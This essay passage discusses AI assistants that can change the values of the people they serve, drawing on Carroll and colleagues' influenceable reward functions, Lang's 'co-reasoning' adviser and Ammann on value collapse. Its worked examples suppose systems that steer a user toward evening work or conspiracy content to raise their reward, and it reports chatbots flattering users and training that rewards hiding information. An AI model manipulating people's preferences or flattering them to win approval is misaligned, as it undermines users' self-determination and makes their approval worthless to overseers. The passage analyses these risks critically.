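The assistant's earlier choices changed her, which raises a further problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model it mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores every step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each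 "cognitive state" the person might be in, and let the system's actions change that state. They call a decision problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

An assistant can score higher by changing Ines's taste. Suppose one evening of work is enough to change it, and she would then rate work at 12. If the assistant leaves her alone, she has dinner with friends every night, which scores 10*h* over *h* evenings. If it changes her, the first evening scores 2 and the others score 12 each, for a total of 12*h* − 10. The second total is higher when *h* is greater than 5, so a system that scores each evening by her ratings at the time, and plans over at least six evenings, does better by changing her. A system that scores every evening by her final ratings does better by changing her even if there is only one evening, by 12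 to 10. A system that uses her initial ratings never does better by changing her in this example.

Carroll and colleagues' own example is Bob, who would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 now and at +100 once he believed them. Under real-time scoring, exposing him comes out ahead from the third step. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to real-time scoring. The standard method of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses, is more like scoring by final ratings, and it can reward flattery or hiding information. Making a system plan less far ahead would remove the incentive in Ines's case, but it can create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses users' trust over a longer period.

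Scoring by initial ratings has problems too. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. A designer could instead choose one set of ratings as correct, such as the fully informed ratings, but she would need a standard for correctness. Serving those ratings may also still change the person into someone who rejects them.

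Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy beats under some reward functions without doing worse under others. An assistant following this rule would never steer Ines toward work, because that would score worse than doing nothing under her earlier reward function, though it could still find her a quicker way home. But in many settings, including Bob's, the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each is either too cautious or liable to cause influence people would not want.

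They also note that the mathematics can't always identify the right objective. If A were an evening of drinking and B an evening at the piano, many people would welcome the change in Ines, though the numbers would be the same. The reward functions in their model score what happens in the world, and can't directly represent a person's objection to how their own ratings changed. A historical view requires that information, and without it the model treats a music teacher and a brainwasher alike.

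### An adviser that has to decide

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a similar choice for AI advisers that aim to help people live by their own values. Lang imagines an adviser that models its user both as she is and as she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. The Anchoring Problem is whether the adviser should "drop anchor" and hold on to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she now says.

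Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks an AI adviser whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of the person she wanted to be, and she answers that this person isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's models may have been wrong from the start, her values may really have changed, or she may be disowning a value she still holds because it is hard to live up to. Saying she "never" held the value suggests the first explanation, and saying she "no longer" holds it suggests the second. The third is difficult to detect because an excuse can sound exactly like a change of mind.

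Lang rejects both blanket policies and recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser can't veto the user's decision, but it needn't revise its models until she explains the change. It asks for more explanation of an abrupt, significant and poorly motivated change than of a small one that is easy to understand.

This would have helped Beth, whose story about her life having gone stale might not have held up under much questioning. It offers less protection against an adviser that has itself changed the user, a possibility missing from Lang's three explanations. Such influence would probably be gradual, with no single step abrupt enough to trigger the stricter standard. The user could also give reasons for her new values. People in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended opinions they had never held, and someone who has written a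 persuasive essay with an assistant already has arguments to give. A company that wanted to change its users could also make the adviser question the company's preferred changes less strictly. An independent record would help, such as ratings that Ines wrote down before she started using the assistant.

### When the system has produced the person who approves

Suppose Ines now says she is glad the assistant got her working in the evenings. She may be sincere, as Beth was, but her approval is evidence that the change was good for her only to the extent that she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If people who change without such help are pleased 90 percent of the time when the change was good for them and 30 percent of the time when it was bad, their approval is three times as likely after a good change as after a bad one. If the assistant leaves 95 percent of users pleased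 either way, their approval is no evidence of whether the change was good.

Asking users whether they are satisfied will therefore tell a company little about whether its software has changed them for the better. Existing chatbots give a milder reason to doubt users' approval. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering responses more, and frequently described the models that gave them as "objective" or "fair". Some of users' apparent approval of a system's judgment may be pleasure at having their own views affirmed.

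Ines's approval would be more informative after a month without the assistant, as with Beth's spring away from philosophy, provided the month could have changed her mind.

### Freezing people at their earlier values

Designers who distrust a person's later approval may be tempted to build systems that serve only the values the person started with. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences when he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Periodically retraining it on his current preferences may not help, because it will have kept those preferences from changing. In another example, Bob already believes in conspiracies when a system learns his ratings. The system will keep showing him conspiracy content and will draw him back if he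 begins to lose interest.

Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Nora Ammann on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate. Ammann connects legitimate value change with self-determination, so legitimacy depends on the person's part in the process, and she regards blocking legitimate change as a harm in itself. A society that kept people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about would restrict their freedom, even if it satisfied every desire they already had. Ammann also adapts John Stuart Mill to argue that people have been wrong about what is valuable so often that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

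She thinks AI could obstruct such change even if no one forbids it. Her argument builds on C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". When a school adopts grade averages, students and teachers pay more attention to what grades measure and less to curiosity or wisdom, and in time they may stop noticing what they have neglected. An AI system that optimizes for a stated measure can strengthen this effect. A manager who reads job applications herself may come across an unusual candidate and realize that she cares about a quality missing from her list of criteria. If software ranks candidates by that list, it will pass over that candidate, and the manager won't learn that she cares about that quality.

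Software that let people's views about means change but held their deepest ends fixed could harm them. When a man comes to love his newborn daughter more than his career, he acquires a new end, and an assistant that protected his earlier priorities by filling his calendar with work would not serve him well.

Ammann's example of everyday use is George, who asks an assistant which hobby to take up. If it matches its suggestions to a fixed list of his values, he may never discover anything he didn't already care about. An assistant that suggested a choir he would never have looked for would be influencing him too, but he would have to go to the rehearsals himself, where he could find out whether he liked singing.
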